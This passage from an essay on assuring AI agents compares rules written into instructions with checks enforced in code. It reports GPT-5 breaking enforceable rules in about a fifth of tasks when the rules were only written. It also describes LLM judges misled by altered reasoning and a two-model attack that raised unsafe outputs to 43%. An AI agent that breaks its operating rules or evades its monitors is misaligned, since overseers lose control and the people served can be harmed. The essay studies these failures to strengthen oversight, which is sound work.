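- using common sense, as in "do not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks".

Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can check. For example, they could block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" would get nothing. They could also enforce a procedure by splitting it among several agents that work in sequence, but this requires redesigning the system.

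The ban on invented information matters most for the bank, because it is one of the floors for the money-laundering agent. The bank could have analysts check a sample of narratives, or use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues warn that such a judge's verdict can change when the instructions are reworded, even if their meaning stays the same. In one study they cite, altering an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider judges better suited to selecting cases for human review than to certifying an agent.

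Checks in code have a large benefit for the rules they can enforce. When the developers only wrote the rules into the instructions, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of the airline tasks, 21% of the car tasks and 23% of the medical tasks. With the checks in place it broke none, because they block every call that would break one. Newer models may well break fewer rules on their own, but the guarantee does not depend on the model, so it would still hold after an upgrade that made other evidence out of date.

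The agents did not become less useful either. GPT-5's success rate rose from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, from 59% to 72% on the car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the medical-records tasks. Only the airline difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking a call helps because the agent receives an error message explaining the reason and can try something else.

None of this protects against failures that no written rule covers. The ordering agent could obey every spending limit and still buy dressings in the wrong size for the children's ward.

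### Can a list of uses bound a general model?

A booking agent has a known job and a few tools. It is less clear that anyone can write an ODD for a general assistant, which people use for whatever they need.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such a model can't be assessed without an ODD, because it has too many applications, and so too many risks, for anybody to evaluate. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general, and developers should likewise assess a general model separately for each intended use. Khlaaf's version of the ODD covers the application, the people involved, the interfaces through which harm could arise, the groups that the law protects from discrimination, and the assets at stake. A model that drafts the hospital's newsletter and also summarises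 patients' notes would need two assessments, because an invented fact that would be embarrassing in the newsletter could be fatal in a summary.

The opposing view is that a list of uses cannot bound a general-purpose agent, because much of its value comes from uses nobody listed. If the hospital could predict everything its staff would ask, it could buy several cheaper, specialised programs instead. Some evidence supports this view. According to Hsu and colleagues, the payments company Stripe runs a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams continually create and change agents on it. The paper describes the ODD of such platforms as "open by construction" and says that a single profile for a whole platform "would be too broad to bind anything." Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents. Five of the 25 sets for specialised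 agents stated checkable rules that applied to all of the agent's work, but none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. That may partly reflect researchers' habits, since most of the sets for specialised agents had no such rules either.

Hsu and colleagues offer a partial solution: limit what agents on a platform can do without listing what people may ask. Their profile for a platform specifies the highest level of autonomy any agent on it can have, the actions unavailable to all of them, and the data each session can reach. A single agent or session that exceeded these limits would disprove the profile. For example, the hospital could let staff ask its assistant anything but give it no tool that can spend money or alter a patient's record.

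Limits on an agent's tools can be frozen and tested like a forbidden action, but they cover only containment. An assistant with no tools can still tell a nurse the wrong dose. Containment can also fail when one or more agents combine steps that are harmless on their own. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, although each model produced them less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

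The hospital therefore has reason to accept part of each position. It can freeze the limits on what a general agent is able to do, but it can claim that the agent performs well only in the uses it has tested. To investigate how much of the agent's use falls outside those tests, the hospital could freeze a list of uses and log every request for three months.

| What the hospital measures | Favours a list of uses | Favours the objection |
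|---|---|---|
| Useful requests that are on the list | Nearly all, after a revision or two | Many are missing, and new uses keep appearing |
| Two reviewers sort the same requests | They usually agree on what is listed | They often disagree |
| The agent receives an unlisted request | It almost always stops or escalates | It often carries on |
| Serious failures in service | About as common as the tests predicted | More common, often from combinations of permitted steps |

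None of these papers reports such a trial. During one, the hospital could treat unlisted requests as exploratory, allowing the agent to draft an answer marked as untested but not to act on it. If forty nurses ask it to compare wound dressings, that task is a good candidate for the next version of the list, and the developers can use the forty requests to help write its test.
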